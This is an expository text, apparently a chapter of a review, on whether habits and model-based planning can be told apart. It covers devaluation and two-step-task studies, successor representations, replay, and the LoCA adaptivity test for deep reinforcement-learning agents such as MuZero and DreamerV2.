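A high model-based score might not reflect planning. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated model-free learners with richer descriptions of their situation. One of them, "reward-as-cue", treats the events of the last round as part of its current state. It learns separately which first choice earns the most reward after a win on pink, a loss on pink, a win on blue and a loss on blue. After enough practice it has a fixed response to each, such as choosing Y after a win on blue. A planner would make the same choice, but this agent makes it without predicting where Y leads.

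Another agent, "latent-state", infers from its recent wins and losses which second screen is currently better, and has a fixed first choice for each answer. Its behaviour closely resembles a planner's. Recurrent neural networks, whose internal activity carries information from one round to the next, can also come to look like planners on this task.

Akam and colleagues mainly used a simplified game in which the usual transition happened 80% of the time. One screen gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these odds swapped from time to time. They simplified the game because planning didn't help in the original, where a simulated planner won 55.7% of rounds and a simple model-free learner won 55.8%. In the simplified game, the planner won 64.9% and the model-free learner 59.4%. A low model-based score in the original game may therefore mean only that a player didn't think planning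 was worth the effort.

In the simplified game, the usual analysis also gave even the simple model-free learner a model-based score above zero. Adding a term to the analysis corrects this, but the corrected analysis still does not distinguish a reward-as-cue learner from a planner.

The people in these studies had instructions about the game and only a few hundred rounds of practice, so they had little opportunity to learn such fixed responses by trial and error. Animals train for much longer and are more likely to learn them. A first devaluation is harder to pass with fixed responses, because the animal has no earlier cases from which to learn what to do when its food becomes disgusting. Repeated tests on the same animal make this easier, since a rat might learn to avoid a particular lever whenever it has eaten its fill of pellets. Passing even a first devaluation does not show that a learner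 plans, because one with a successor representation, a stored table of how often each future state is expected to follow the present one, can pass it too.

### The same people on both tests

If the two-step task and the devaluation test measure the same thing, people who do well on one should do well on the other. Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, checked this by giving both to 18 healthy men. In the devaluation test, the men learned which of two pictures was more likely to bring a squirt of chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they found it unpleasant, and chose between the pictures again with neither drink on offer.

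Thirteen men had usable results on both measures. Those with higher model-based scores also turned away more from the devalued drink, with a rank correlation of 0.71. The correlation was 0.50 when the researchers used the fitted weight $w$ instead. They used one-tailed tests, and the second correlation would not be significant at the usual two-tailed threshold. With 13 people, a correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about zero to 0.8.

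Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had much larger samples in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*. In their first experiment, 90 people played two interleaved versions of the two-step task online, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each choice cost a cent. After 200 rounds, the experimenters announced that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour were worth nothing. Players then had ten chances to respond in each game without seeing the results, and any response for the worthless coins lost them money.

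A player's sensitivity to devaluation was the number of responses for the good coins minus the number for the worthless ones. Sensitivity scores clustered at 0, where players responded equally in both games, and at 10, where they responded only for the good coins. Players whose model-based score was one standard deviation higher were about 1.3 points more sensitive to devaluation. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.3, so the two measures agreed much less closely than Friedel's did, though noise in individual scores would lower the correlation.

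Players knew which coins were worthless, because when they could collect coins freely, they took an average of 5.4 good ones and 0.6 worthless ones. Gillan and colleagues also checked whether general understanding explained the link, using the number of times each player had failed a quiz on the instructions, and found that it did not. But a quiz before the game is a rough measure, and the later devaluation studies with snacks and money show how easily misunderstanding can be mistaken for habit.

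The border of the screen also showed which coin was at stake, so a player could have stopped responding without using anything learned in the game. The second experiment, with 95 new people, removed this shortcut. It used a single game in which one of the two second screens paid gold coins and the other paid silver. For the last 50 rounds before the devaluation, the coins that were about to become worthless came up on 90% of visits to their screen and the others on 10%, which drew players towards the choice that would later be wrong. People with higher model-based scores were again more likely to abandon that choice.

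In all three samples, the model-free score had no detectable relation to devaluation sensitivity. If people failed the devaluation test because strong model-free learning controlled their choices, a high model-free score should have predicted failure. These results suggest that the people who failed were poor planners, but not necessarily that they had strong habits. Friedel and colleagues point out that neither of their tasks involved overtraining and that the payoffs in the two-step task kept changing, so habits may have had little chance to form. Another possible explanation is that habits are not stored values.

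### Habits without values

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, return to the older idea that a stimulus triggers a habit directly. In the model that Miller and colleagues built, habits grow because the agent repeats an action, whatever the action brings. In its simplest form, the learning rule is

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha_H\,[c - H(s,a)],$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the strength of the habit of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha_H$ sets how quickly habits change. The number $c$ is 1 if the agent has just taken that action in that state, and 0 if it took a different one. The rule contains no reward. A goal-directed learner has to find out what pays, and the actions it keeps choosing become habits.

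In the earlier choice between Left and Right, an agent that has lately gone Left 80% of the time has a habit strength of about 0.8 for Left, and making the food worthless does not change this. On the first choice after devaluation, a value-free habit therefore favours Left just as a stored value does, and a devaluation test cannot distinguish them. If the agent then goes Left and reaches the worthless food, the stored value of Left falls from 1 to 0.5 with the learning rate from before. The strength of a value-free habit instead rises from 0.8 to 0.82 if $\alpha_H$ is 0.1, because the agent has repeated the action. Such a habit weakens only when the agent does something else. If habits depended mainly on value, by contrast, relearning an outcome's value should be enough to change them, as the Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition, not reward* (2019) points out.

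Turner and Balleine's poisoned rats pressed much less once pressing delivered pellets again. A stored value explains this more directly, but Miller's theory can still explain it if the pellets returned control to the goal-directed learner.

In a book chapter, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the idea that habits come from repetition to William James, Thorndike and Hull. Thorndike and Hull fit this idea poorly, since reward was central to both their theories. The review *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* takes a position in between. It holds that people repeat what has often brought rewards in a given setting, but that the setting later triggers the behaviour without any goal.

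Miller and colleagues count perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its result, as evidence for their view. Players of the two-step task reliably show this tendency, but it is less clear that it makes people fail devaluation tests. Gillan's first experiment showed no detectable link between repeating choices and adjusting to the devaluation, and in the second, players who adjusted better repeated their choices more. Some of this repetition probably came from sensible learning, since the game changes slowly and an option that was good several rounds ago is often still good.

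A cleaner test would vary how often people perform an action without making it more rewarding. Watson and colleagues came close to this with an ice-cream game, in which players were no less flexible with the vehicles they had seen most often. This counts against a simple repetition rule, although more practice might have given a different result.

Reward schedules are also a problem for that rule. Rats usually press faster on ratio schedules than on interval schedules, so repetition alone should produce habits sooner there, but habits form sooner on interval schedules. Miller's full model does reproduce this effect, but the effect has to come from something other than repetition, such as a goal-directed learner that keeps more control when faster pressing clearly earns more reward.

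The most direct evidence for learning by repetition comes from mice. Technology Networks' *Why Do We Keep Doing Things That Don’t Feel Rewarding?* describes a dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum that reflects an "action prediction error", the difference between the action a mouse takes and the action expected in that situation. When researchers boosted this signal as mice made a choice, the mice became more likely to repeat that choice, although the reward stayed the same. The boost did not make them move more often or faster in an open space, so it was not simply triggering movement. Neuroscience News' *Two Learning Systems in the Brain Reveal How Habits Are Formed* reports that damage to the tail of the striatum prevents mice from forming habits.

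The mouse result supports a value-free process that works alongside learning from reward. In simulations, the action signal didn't help on its own, but it made learning faster and steadier when added to a reward-based learner. A brain could therefore store both how good an action has been and how often it has performed it. An action can be repeated more often and still be sensitive to its outcome. To test for insensitivity, researchers would need to strengthen a choice in this way, devalue its reward in a different setting, and see whether the mice still made the choice in extinction.

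## A learner that passes one test and fails the next

A rat that presses less for a food it no longer wants must have stored some connection between the lever and that food. It could store how often pressing ends in that food and look this up when the food's worth changes, instead of tracing the steps from lever to food each time it chooses.

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, showed how an agent can learn predictions of this kind. He was studying how an agent should apply what it learns about one state to others. He argued that it should treat two states as similar if similar states tend to follow them, so he described each state by the states that tend to follow it, a description called the successor representation.

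### Counting future visits

A successor learner stores a table $M$ of expected future visits. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$, the entry for a later state $\tilde{s}$ is

$$M^{\pi}(s,a,\tilde{s}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{1}(s_{t+1}=\tilde{s}) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 whenever the agent is in $\tilde{s}$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts visits, and $\gamma$ makes later visits count for less. The agent separately learns a reward $R(\tilde{s})$ for each state. The value of an action is then each expected visit multiplied by the reward there, added up over all states:

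$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s}} M^{\pi}(s,a,\tilde{s})\,R(\tilde{s}).$$

In the earlier example, Left led to room A and food worth 1, and Right led to room B and water worth 0.5, with $\gamma = 1$. If we treat the food and the water as states of their own, a fully trained agent has this table:

| Action | Room A | Room B | Food | Water |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Left from the start | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
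| Right from the start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Forward in room A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Forward in room B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The rooms themselves bring no reward, so Left is worth 1 and Right 0.5, the same values that the model-free learner had stored.

The agent can learn the table by temporal-difference learning, with visits in place of rewards. After taking $a$ in $s$ and arriving in $s'$, where it next takes $a'$, it updates every entry in the row for $(s,a)$:

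$$M(s,a,\tilde{s}) \leftarrow M(s,a,\tilde{s}) + \alpha\left[\mathbb{1}(s'=\tilde{s}) + \gamma M(s',a',\tilde{s}) - M(s,a,\tilde{s})\right].$$

If the learning rate is 0.5 and every entry in the table starts at 0, the food entry in the Left row is still 0 after the first trip Left, because the table does not yet link room A to food. The second trip raises the entry to 0.25. The model-free learner's value for Left grew in the same way. But the successor learner stores a count of visits to the food separately from the food's value, while the model-free learner stores only their product.

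This separation is enough to pass a devaluation test. When the experimenter makes the food worthless and lets the agent discover this in room A, the reward for food falls to 0 and the table stays the same. Back at the start, the agent computes

$$Q(\text{Left}) = 1 \times 0 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0,$$

$$Q(\text{Right}) = 0 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

and goes Right on its first trip. It has not looked ahead to room A or to the food. It has only multiplied an old row of the table by the new rewards, which takes about as little work as looking up a stored value.

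The drawback is memory, since the table needs an entry for every pair of states. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, simulated mazes with 100 squares, so a table for one of them has 10,000 entries. In one simulation, the agent wandered for 25,000 steps without reward. It was then placed directly on one square 20 times and rewarded there, much as Seward fed his rats in one end box of a T-maze. When it returned to the start, its values immediately pointed along the shortest path to that square. A model-free learner that could also look one step ahead had learned nothing about the route. Latent learning therefore shows that a rat has stored something about the layout, but not that it plans.

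Newer methods avoid the enormous table by counting features that many states share. Carvalho and colleagues explain how these *successor features* work. If each state has a list of features $\phi(s)$, and the agent has a list of weights $w$ for how much it currently wants each feature, the reward is

$$R(s) = \phi(s)^{\top} w.$$

The agent stores how much of each feature it expects after each action, and multiplies these amounts by the weights $w$ when it chooses. If the features are food and water, hunger could set the weights to 1 and 0, and thirst could set them to 0 and 1. If Spence and Lippitt's rats learned this way, having walked past food and water when they wanted neither, they would go to the correct arm in either state without planning a route.

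### When the rooms change places

The experimenter now restores the food's value to 1 and performs a transition revaluation, swapping the rooms' outcomes so that room A leads to the water and room B to the food. As before, the agent learns about the change without facing the choice it will later make, because the experimenter places it in each room several times but never at the start.

Since the swap, the agent has walked forward in both rooms, so it corrects the two bottom rows of its table. It has not gone Left or Right, so the two top rows are out of date. Left still has a 1 under food, which makes it worth 1, and Right is still worth 0.5. The agent goes Left and finds water. A model-based learner combines its old knowledge that Left leads to room A with its new knowledge that room A leads to water, so it values Left at 0.5 and Right at 1, and goes Right.

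Experience doesn't quickly correct the successor learner's choice. Its first trip Left moves half of the food entry to water, which lowers the value of Left to 0.75, and the second lowers it to 0.625. Further trips never bring it below 0.5, the value the agent still assigns to Right. The agent must therefore sometimes explore an action that looks worse to discover that Right leads to food now.

Russek and colleagues found the same failure in a simulated version of Tolman's detour problem. They trained an agent to reach a reward, then built a wall across its usual route and placed the agent next to the wall 40 times so it could learn about it. From its starting position, the agent still headed for the wall. They tried a wide range of settings and found none that let the agent pass the test.

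The agent would still fail if it learned with eligibility traces, which are fading records of the states it has just passed through. Traces let one event update several earlier rows at once. Researchers have usually assumed that people learn successor representations with a one-step rule like the one above, but Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) point out in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* that hardly anyone has tested this. They use people's reaction times to sequences of events to compare the one-step rule with alternatives that use traces. Traces would speed up learning on a whole trip through the maze, but an agent that the experimenter places directly in room A has no trace of the start, so it would not update the start's row.

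### A reward off the usual route

The counts in the table also depend on how the agent behaved while learning them. Suppose the layout and rewards are the original ones, except that room B also has an empty corner. The agent has learned to ignore the corner and drink the water, so its row for Right has a 1 under water and a 0 under the corner. The experimenter then puts honey worth 2 in the corner and places the agent there until it has learned the new reward.

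The best plan from the start is now to go Right and turn into the corner. But the successor learner multiplies the honey's reward of 2 by the 0 in its table, so Right is still worth 0.5 and the agent goes Left for the food. Russek and colleagues call this change policy revaluation. The agent has learned the new reward, and the maze hasn't changed, but the agent still makes predictions as if it will keep making its old choices.

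An ordinary devaluation can cause the same problem. Suppose Left leads to room A, which offers a choice between food worth 1 and juice worth 0.8, and Right leads to water. The agent has always taken the food. When the food becomes worthless, a model-based learner still goes Left because it can get the juice there. A successor learner goes Right for the water because its row for Left reflects its past choices and so contains no juice. An experimenter who looked only at the first turn would call the model-based learner habitual and the successor learner goal-directed.

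Carvalho and colleagues describe a partial solution called generalized policy improvement. The agent stores successor features for several policies it has learned. Given new rewards, it calculates each action's value under each old policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the agent once learned to visit the corner of room B, perhaps because it used to hold food, the features for that policy include the corner. Right is then worth 2, and the agent finds the honey. If none of its policies led there, it still fails. A policy revaluation test therefore has to use a route that the agent has not practised, or the agent could succeed by reusing a stored policy instead of making a new plan. Generalized policy improvement also doesn't correct the table after the rooms have changed places, because the features for every stored policy would reflect the old connections.

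Dependence on past behaviour may also help to explain why rats' experience of a maze before it held food affected how they learned afterwards. The 2026 paper *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* attributes this effect to learning a successor representation during exploration. The effect would be harder to explain in a planner with a complete and accurate map, though rats that explore differently may also end up with different maps.

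### People on both tests

The three learners make different predictions when an experimenter changes either rewards or transitions, and Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, compared the two changes in people. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* sets out the design in three phases:

1. People see two sequences of three stimuli, each followed by a different reward.
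2. They see shortened sequences that begin with the second stimulus. In the reward condition, the stimuli follow each other as before but the two rewards have swapped. In the transition condition, the two final stimuli have swapped, and each keeps its own reward.
3. They say which of the two first stimuli they prefer.

The first stimuli do not appear in the second phase, so people cannot learn directly that those stimuli now lead to something else. Someone who stored only a value for each first stimulus would keep the old preference in both conditions, while a planner would reverse it in both. A pure successor learner would reverse it after the rewards changed but not after the transitions changed.

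People adjusted less well to changed transitions than to changed rewards. This result fits neither a pure planner, which should adjust equally well to both, nor a learner that stores only values. Russek and colleagues think people may rely at least partly on a successor representation. They also report that people were worse at policy revaluation than at reward revaluation.

In both conditions, the second stimulus of each sequence now leads to the other reward. A person who remembered this, and which first stimulus came before it, could ignore the final stimulus and do equally well in both conditions. The gap in performance suggests that people's expectations at the first stimulus already included the final one, as a row in a successor table does.

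A planner with an imperfect memory could also produce a gap. People may find a new order of events harder to learn than a new reward, because the new order contradicts a sequence they have just learned. An experimenter could check by asking people, before the last phase, what now follows each second stimulus. If those who answer correctly still prefer the wrong first stimulus, poor memory for the change is not the reason. People in this task also state a preference and do not have to work for anything, so the task is less like the rat experiments than its logic suggests.

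Momennejad and colleagues say their findings point to a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit", a phrase that *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* repeats. A habit in this sense is a prediction about what follows what. The person can still respond at once to a change in what they want.

### Rebuilding the table

Russek and colleagues did not think the basic successor learner could explain everything animals do, because there is some evidence that animals can solve detours. They proposed two ways to update the learner's table.

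One learner keeps a model of single steps and rebuilds the table whenever it has to choose. Let $T^{\pi}$ hold the probability of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the agent's usual policy. Multiplying $T^{\pi}$ by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. For a table with one row per state, which also counts the visit the agent is making now, this gives

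$$M^{\pi} = I + \gamma T^{\pi} + \gamma^2 (T^{\pi})^2 + \dots = (I - \gamma T^{\pi})^{-1},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. When the rooms change places, the agent corrects the single steps out of each room. The next time it rebuilds the table, it connects Left to room A, and room A to the water, so it goes Right.

This agent still misses the honey because it rebuilds the table from its usual policy, which is to drink in room B. It could avoid this by first working out the best action in room B, but it would need to know the rewards while it was still predicting the states. Russek and colleagues assume that the brain cannot do this when choosing, because they think the cortex predicts states and passes the result to the striatum, which learns about reward. If the brain is not organized this way, the limitation does not apply.

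The other learner, SR-Dyna, corrects its table between choices. It stores steps it has taken, such as "Left led to room A", and replays a random sample of them, favouring recent ones. For each replayed step, it updates the table as if it had just taken that step and would next take the action that now looks best. This is how it can find the honey.

Suppose this agent has learned about both rooms in the swapped maze and then replays its old trips from the start. With a learning rate of 0.5, one replay of each trip leaves Left and Right both worth 0.75. After a second replay of each, Left is worth 0.625 and Right 0.875. The agent goes Right on its next real choice, though it has not walked from the start since the swap.

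Replay can also rescue a learner that stores only action values. Richard Sutton's earlier Dyna method replays remembered steps to update those values directly. With enough replay, such a learner passes every test here, including devaluation. Russek and colleagues' simulations give this pattern:

| Learner | Changed reward | Changed transition | New policy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored values, no replay | Fails | Fails | Fails |
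| Stored values, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Successor table, no replay | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Successor table rebuilt from a model | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor table, enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Model-based planning | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The agent can need many remembered steps. It drew 10,000 in the policy test, but Russek and colleagues chose them in the simplest possible way and expect that an agent with a better rule for choosing them would need fewer.

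The learners in this table do not divide neatly into model-free and model-based. The basic successor learner uses the standard model-free learning rule and chooses by looking up a row, without simulating any future. But the row predicts which states will follow, and Russek and colleagues admit that a learner that stores such predictions is arguably not model-free. Janner (2021) makes a similar point about machine learning in *The successor representation, gamma-models, and infinite-horizon prediction*. Researchers in that field routinely sort algorithms by whether they predict future states, but he prefers to ask how an algorithm makes its predictions, which leaves room for methods between the two classes.

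Evidence from the brain was one reason to look for a method between model-free learning and full model-based planning. Damage to the dorsomedial striatum stops rats from adjusting to devaluation, while damage to the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum has the opposite effect. Both regions receive dopamine, which researchers usually connect with model-free prediction errors, but dopamine also seems to affect how much people use model-based strategies. This is puzzling if planning is entirely separate from model-free learning. Russek and colleagues suggest that both regions learn about reward in the same way but from different inputs. The dorsolateral striatum would receive only the current state, and the dorsomedial striatum would receive the future states expected to follow it. The proposal fits the damage studies, but those studies don't test it against other explanations.

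### A second change to separate the learners

Most of the evidence that animals and people plan comes from experiments that change the reward. A successor table is enough to explain the lever-pressing results, and Russek and colleagues say it is also enough to explain results from the two-step task, where only the payoffs vary. The correlation Gillan and colleagues found between performance on that task and on a devaluation test does not show that either measures planning, because people with a better successor table should do better on both.

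Rest before the test also matters. Rats that have learned to dislike a food that made them sick often have a night before the lever test, which may give them time to replay old presses, whereas rats fed pellets until full usually go straight to the test. A learner with only stored values would depend on that interval to pass, but a successor learner would pass even if its replay were disrupted. Russek and colleagues cite some evidence that a distracting task during a choice does not impair people's adjustment to changed rewards, and other evidence that extra time before a choice helps in tests that resemble policy revaluation. Both results fit a successor table that replay keeps up to date.

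Contingency degradation changes what an action leads to, but a model-free learner can pass the test without learning those transitions. The rat normally keeps pressing while the free pellets arrive, so it can relearn the value of pressing from experience. Russek and colleagues think the real puzzle is why animals ever fail the test.

Most detour experiments have a similar flaw, because the animal starts from its usual place, walks into the barrier, and so can update its predictions for the whole route. Tolman and Honzik's three-path maze is more informative. After meeting the barrier on the short path, a basic successor learner would have tried the middle path next, whereas the rats mostly took the long one. But the experiment is disputed, so it is weak evidence. The evidence from people is somewhat better. Simon and Daw gave people a maze whose layout kept changing, and a model-based learner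 described the participants' choices better than a basic successor learner did.

Testing changed transitions alongside changed rewards would distinguish the basic successor learner from a planner, which devaluation alone cannot do. To distinguish a planner from a learner that has had plenty of time to replay, experimenters would have to limit the time for replay or offer something entirely new. Replay draws only on past experience, so it cannot explain how people judge whether they would like tea-flavoured jelly without having tried it.

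A lever experiment could combine both kinds of change. Rats would first learn that pressing a lever brings a tone and then pellets, and that pulling a chain brings a click and then sugar. With the lever and chain removed, the experimenter would follow the tone with sugar and the click with pellets, and then make the pellets disgusting. In a test without sounds or food, a rat that plans should prefer the lever, because the tone now leads to sugar. A rat with an old successor table should prefer the chain, because its row for the lever still lists pellets. A rat that has stored only values should use the lever and chain about equally.

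## Deep agents with world models that did not adapt

A planner with an accurate table of transitions and rewards passes every test described so far. But a table needs a separate entry for every state, and an agent with a camera almost never sees the same image twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, whose adjustable weights turn an input such as an image into a prediction. Researchers call the network a world model if it predicts where actions lead and what reward they bring. Google DeepMind's MuZero has a world model, and it had the best results on Atari video games when it appeared.

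Researchers mostly compared agents with world models by how much experience they needed to learn a single task. An agent can learn one task quickly for other reasons, such as good exploration, so a high score doesn't show that it would use its world model to respond to a changed outcome. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) used the logic of experiments on people and animals to design a more direct test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA).

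### Less reward at one end

The agent moves around a space with two endpoints, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the trial. The test has three phases:

1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains across the whole space until its learning has settled.
2. T1 now pays only 1. Every trial starts close to T1, inside an area that the agent cannot leave, so it experiences the new reward but sees nothing of the rest of the space.
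3. The rewards stay as they were in phase 2, and the agent trains across the whole space again. At intervals, the experimenters pause its learning and start it roughly halfway between T1 and T2 to see where it goes.

An agent that makes full use of what it learned in phase 2 will head for T2 at the first evaluation, almost regardless of distance. In the simplest version, a grid 25 squares long, van Seijen and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.97, so a reward loses half its value in about 23 steps. Twice the reward is therefore worth up to 22 extra steps, and from almost every square the best destination is T1 before the change and T2 after it.

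Each part of the test has a counterpart in the experiments with rats, but none of them matches exactly:

| Step | Rats at a lever | Agents in LoCA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Pressing earns a pellet | Going to T1 earns 4 | The agent learns a long route, not a single action |
| Devaluation | With no lever present, the rat learns to dislike the pellet | Near T1, the agent learns that T1 pays 1 | The agent still takes the last few steps to T1 |
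| Comparison | A second food keeps its worth | T2 still pays 2 | The agent has to go to T2, not just avoid T1 |
| Extinction test | Pressing produces no pellets | Learning stops while the agent moves | The agent can still reach T1 and T2 |
| Rewarded test | Pressing produces pellets again | Training resumes everywhere | The LoCA score includes this relearning |

LoCA also devalues the outcome differently from the rat experiments. A rat's pellets lose value because the rat has become sick or full, whereas LoCA reduces the reward itself, as if the rat found one pellet in the tray instead of four. A standard reinforcement learner receives reward only as a number, so it cannot distinguish the two cases, and LoCA cannot provide evidence about incentive learning.

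The agent also gets far more experience of the change than a rat does. A few bouts of sickness are enough to put the animal off a food, whereas later LoCA experiments kept agents near T1 for hundreds of thousands of steps. That is long enough for an agent to learn the new reward, but also to forget what else it has learned.

### Zero for a planner, but not for MuZero

Van Seijen and colleagues score an agent by how much training it wastes in phase 3 before it reliably goes to T2. If $f_i$ is the fraction of runs in evaluation $i$ that reach T2 within a time limit, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between evaluations, the LoCA regret is

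$$\text{regret} = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} (1 - f_i)\,\Delta.$$

Suppose the evaluations are 500 steps apart, and the agent reaches T2 in none of the runs at the first evaluation, half of them at the second, and all of them after that. Its regret is $500 + 250 = 750$ steps. An agent scores 0 only if it reaches T2 in every run from the first evaluation on.

On the grid, van Seijen and colleagues also measured how much training each learner wasted when it learned the new task from scratch, without phases 1 and 2. These are some of the results, in thousands of steps:

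| Learner | From scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planner that recomputes all its values at every step | 7.29 | 0 |
| Same planner with a tenth of the learning rate | 78.79 | 0 |
| Learner with a model that corrects only the current state's value | 10.25 | 1.72 |
| Sarsa, a model-free method, with eligibility traces | 30.09 | 14.92 |
| Q-learning, the model-free rule described earlier | 68.25 | 39.52 |

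The planner with the low learning rate took longer than Q-learning to learn the task from scratch, but after phases 1 and 2 it went straight to T2. A comparison based only on single-task learning speed would have ranked it last in the table.

MuZero was tested on a harder task based on the standard Mountain Car problem, in which a cart with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. T1 was at the top of the hill, and T2 was at the bottom of the valley with the cart almost at rest. Near the top, every action pushed the cart towards T1, which kept it from leaving. MuZero's best LoCA regret was 2.24 thousand steps, against 7.30 thousand for Sarsa. When trained from scratch with the same settings, MuZero did slightly worse than Sarsa (15.21 against 12.55), so its advantage came from what it had learned beforehand.

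But 2.24 is the best result from six settings, and the worst, 6.12, is too close to Sarsa's score to distinguish the two methods. Van Seijen and colleagues used a public reimplementation of MuZero, not DeepMind's code. They also tried to test PlaNet, which learns a world model from images, but it could not learn the task.

### A yes-or-no test

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) argue that scores like MuZero's 2.24 do not show how close an agent is to a planner, even though 2.24 seems to put MuZero most of the way there from Sarsa. An agent with any regret above 0 has not fully used the information from phase 2, and the size of its regret depends on how fast it relearns in phase 3, when it can experience the whole space again. Almost any learner can relearn then, with or without a model. The score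 also depends on the time limit and on where the evaluations start. If the environment is partly random, even a perfect agent may sometimes end up at T1 by accident and so never score 0.

Wan and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a yes-or-no classification. They evaluate the agent during all phases and compare its average reward with the best possible. An agent is adaptive if it gets close to the best possible reward in both phase 1 and phase 2, and non-adaptive if it does so only in phase 1. They don't classify agents that never learn the original task, such as PlaNet on Mountain Car. Phase 3 becomes an optional check, much like the rewarded test with rats. An agent that still does badly there may be unable to learn the new task at all, so its failure in phase 2 is only weak evidence that it can't use its model.

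The new test compared three methods that learn a tabular model and use it to correct one stored state value at each step. The first corrects the value of a randomly chosen state, and the second corrects only the value of the current state. The third also picks states at random, but its model predicts two steps ahead instead of one. The methods trained for 100,000 steps in phase 1 and 50,000 in phase 2, on a grid where a quarter of the moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only the first adapted.

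The learner that scored 1.72 in the earlier table also corrects only the current state's value. Its low score probably came from relearning quickly in phase 3, and MuZero's low score may have the same cause.

Sarsa collected more reward in phase 2 than either of the model-based methods that failed, because it still went to T1 for a reward of 1 while they mostly moved back and forth and got no reward. Counting only visits to T1 would have made these two methods seem sensitive to the change, since they no longer went straight there. A single-lever experiment with rats has the same weakness, because it can show that a rat presses less but not whether the rat would choose something better.

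### Values and predictions left over from the old task

Wan and colleagues identify four causes of failure. Two of them can affect even a small table. To see how, imagine four squares in a row between T1 and T2, numbered from the T1 end. Square 1 is in the area that the agent cannot leave. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the values after phase 1 are:

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
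| After phase 1 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.24 | 2.92 |
| Correct after the change | 1 | 1.62 | 1.8 | 2 |

One cause of failure is that the agent relies on stored values and corrects them only for states it visits. In phase 2, this agent visits only square 1, so that square's value falls to 1 and the others stay the same. If the agent then starts on square 3, moving to square 2 looks worth $0.9 \times 3.6 = 3.24$ and moving to square 4 only $0.9 \times 2.92 = 2.62$, so it moves to square 2. From there, moving to square 1 looks worth 0.9 and returning to square 3 looks worth $0.9 \times 3.24 = 2.92$, so it goes back. With its learning paused, the agent will move between these two squares forever, although its model contains the correct route to T2 and the correct reward for reaching it. Correcting randomly chosen states avoids this because it keeps updating squares 2, 3 and 4, without the agent visiting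 them, until their values are correct.

Wan and colleagues think this partly explains MuZero's result. MuZero searches ahead in its model before each move, but relies on stored values where the search stops. In the Mountain Car experiment, it ran 50 simulations per move, each extending the search by about one step, and the endpoints were 80 to 120 steps away. Its choices therefore depended heavily on stored values. MuZero trains those values by replaying past trips, but it uses targets computed during the original trips, so replaying an old trip through the middle of the valley trains it again on T1's old value.

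An agent can also fail to adapt because its model's predictions depend on the old policy. From square 3, a two-step model predicts where the agent will be after it moves to square 4 and takes one more step. In phase 1 the agent nearly always turned back at square 4 to head for T1, so the model predicts a return to square 3 and cannot connect the move to square 4 with T2. In the 2020 grid experiments, a one-step model had a LoCA regret of 1.68 thousand steps, a two-step model 24.87 thousand and a five-step model 34.77 thousand. The order was reversed when the agents learned from scratch, with the five-step model wasting the least training.

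A successor learner without replay should fail here too, as it did when it missed the honey in room B. LoCA is a policy revaluation as well as a devaluation, because it requires a series of moves that the agent used to avoid.

### World models trained on the wrong memories

PlaNet and DreamerV2 both learn a world model from images. PlaNet uses its model to compare thousands of possible action sequences and takes the first action of the best one it finds. DreamerV2 instead trains a separate policy on sequences generated by its model, and that policy chooses its actions.

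Wan and colleagues tested both agents on a simulated arm with two joints. The agent had to move the arm's tip to one of two targets in opposite corners of the image, which served as T1 and T2. If the agent tried to leave the area around T1, the simulation put the arm back in its previous position. In phase 2, PlaNet had 250,000 steps in that area and DreamerV2 had 500,000. Neither adapted, even with the settings that worked best.

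These agents did not adapt because each trains its world model on samples from a replay buffer, a large store of past experience. This is usually harmless. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that old experience doesn't spoil Dreamer's world model when the policy changes, because the effects of an action don't depend on why the agent took it. But when the reward changes, the rewards recorded in the old experience become wrong.

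Old data interferes with new data in a simple way. Suppose that a share $p$ of the buffer's samples from T1 dates from phase 1. If the network minimises its squared error and cannot tell old samples from new ones, it will predict the average,

$$4p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 3p.$$

This is more than T2's reward of 2 whenever $p$ is above one third. An agent can therefore experience the lower reward thousands of times and still have a model that predicts more reward at T1 than at T2. PlaNet and DreamerV2 overestimated T1's reward when they kept their old data. They also did badly in phase 3, and DreamerV2 kept going to the worse target even after much longer training.

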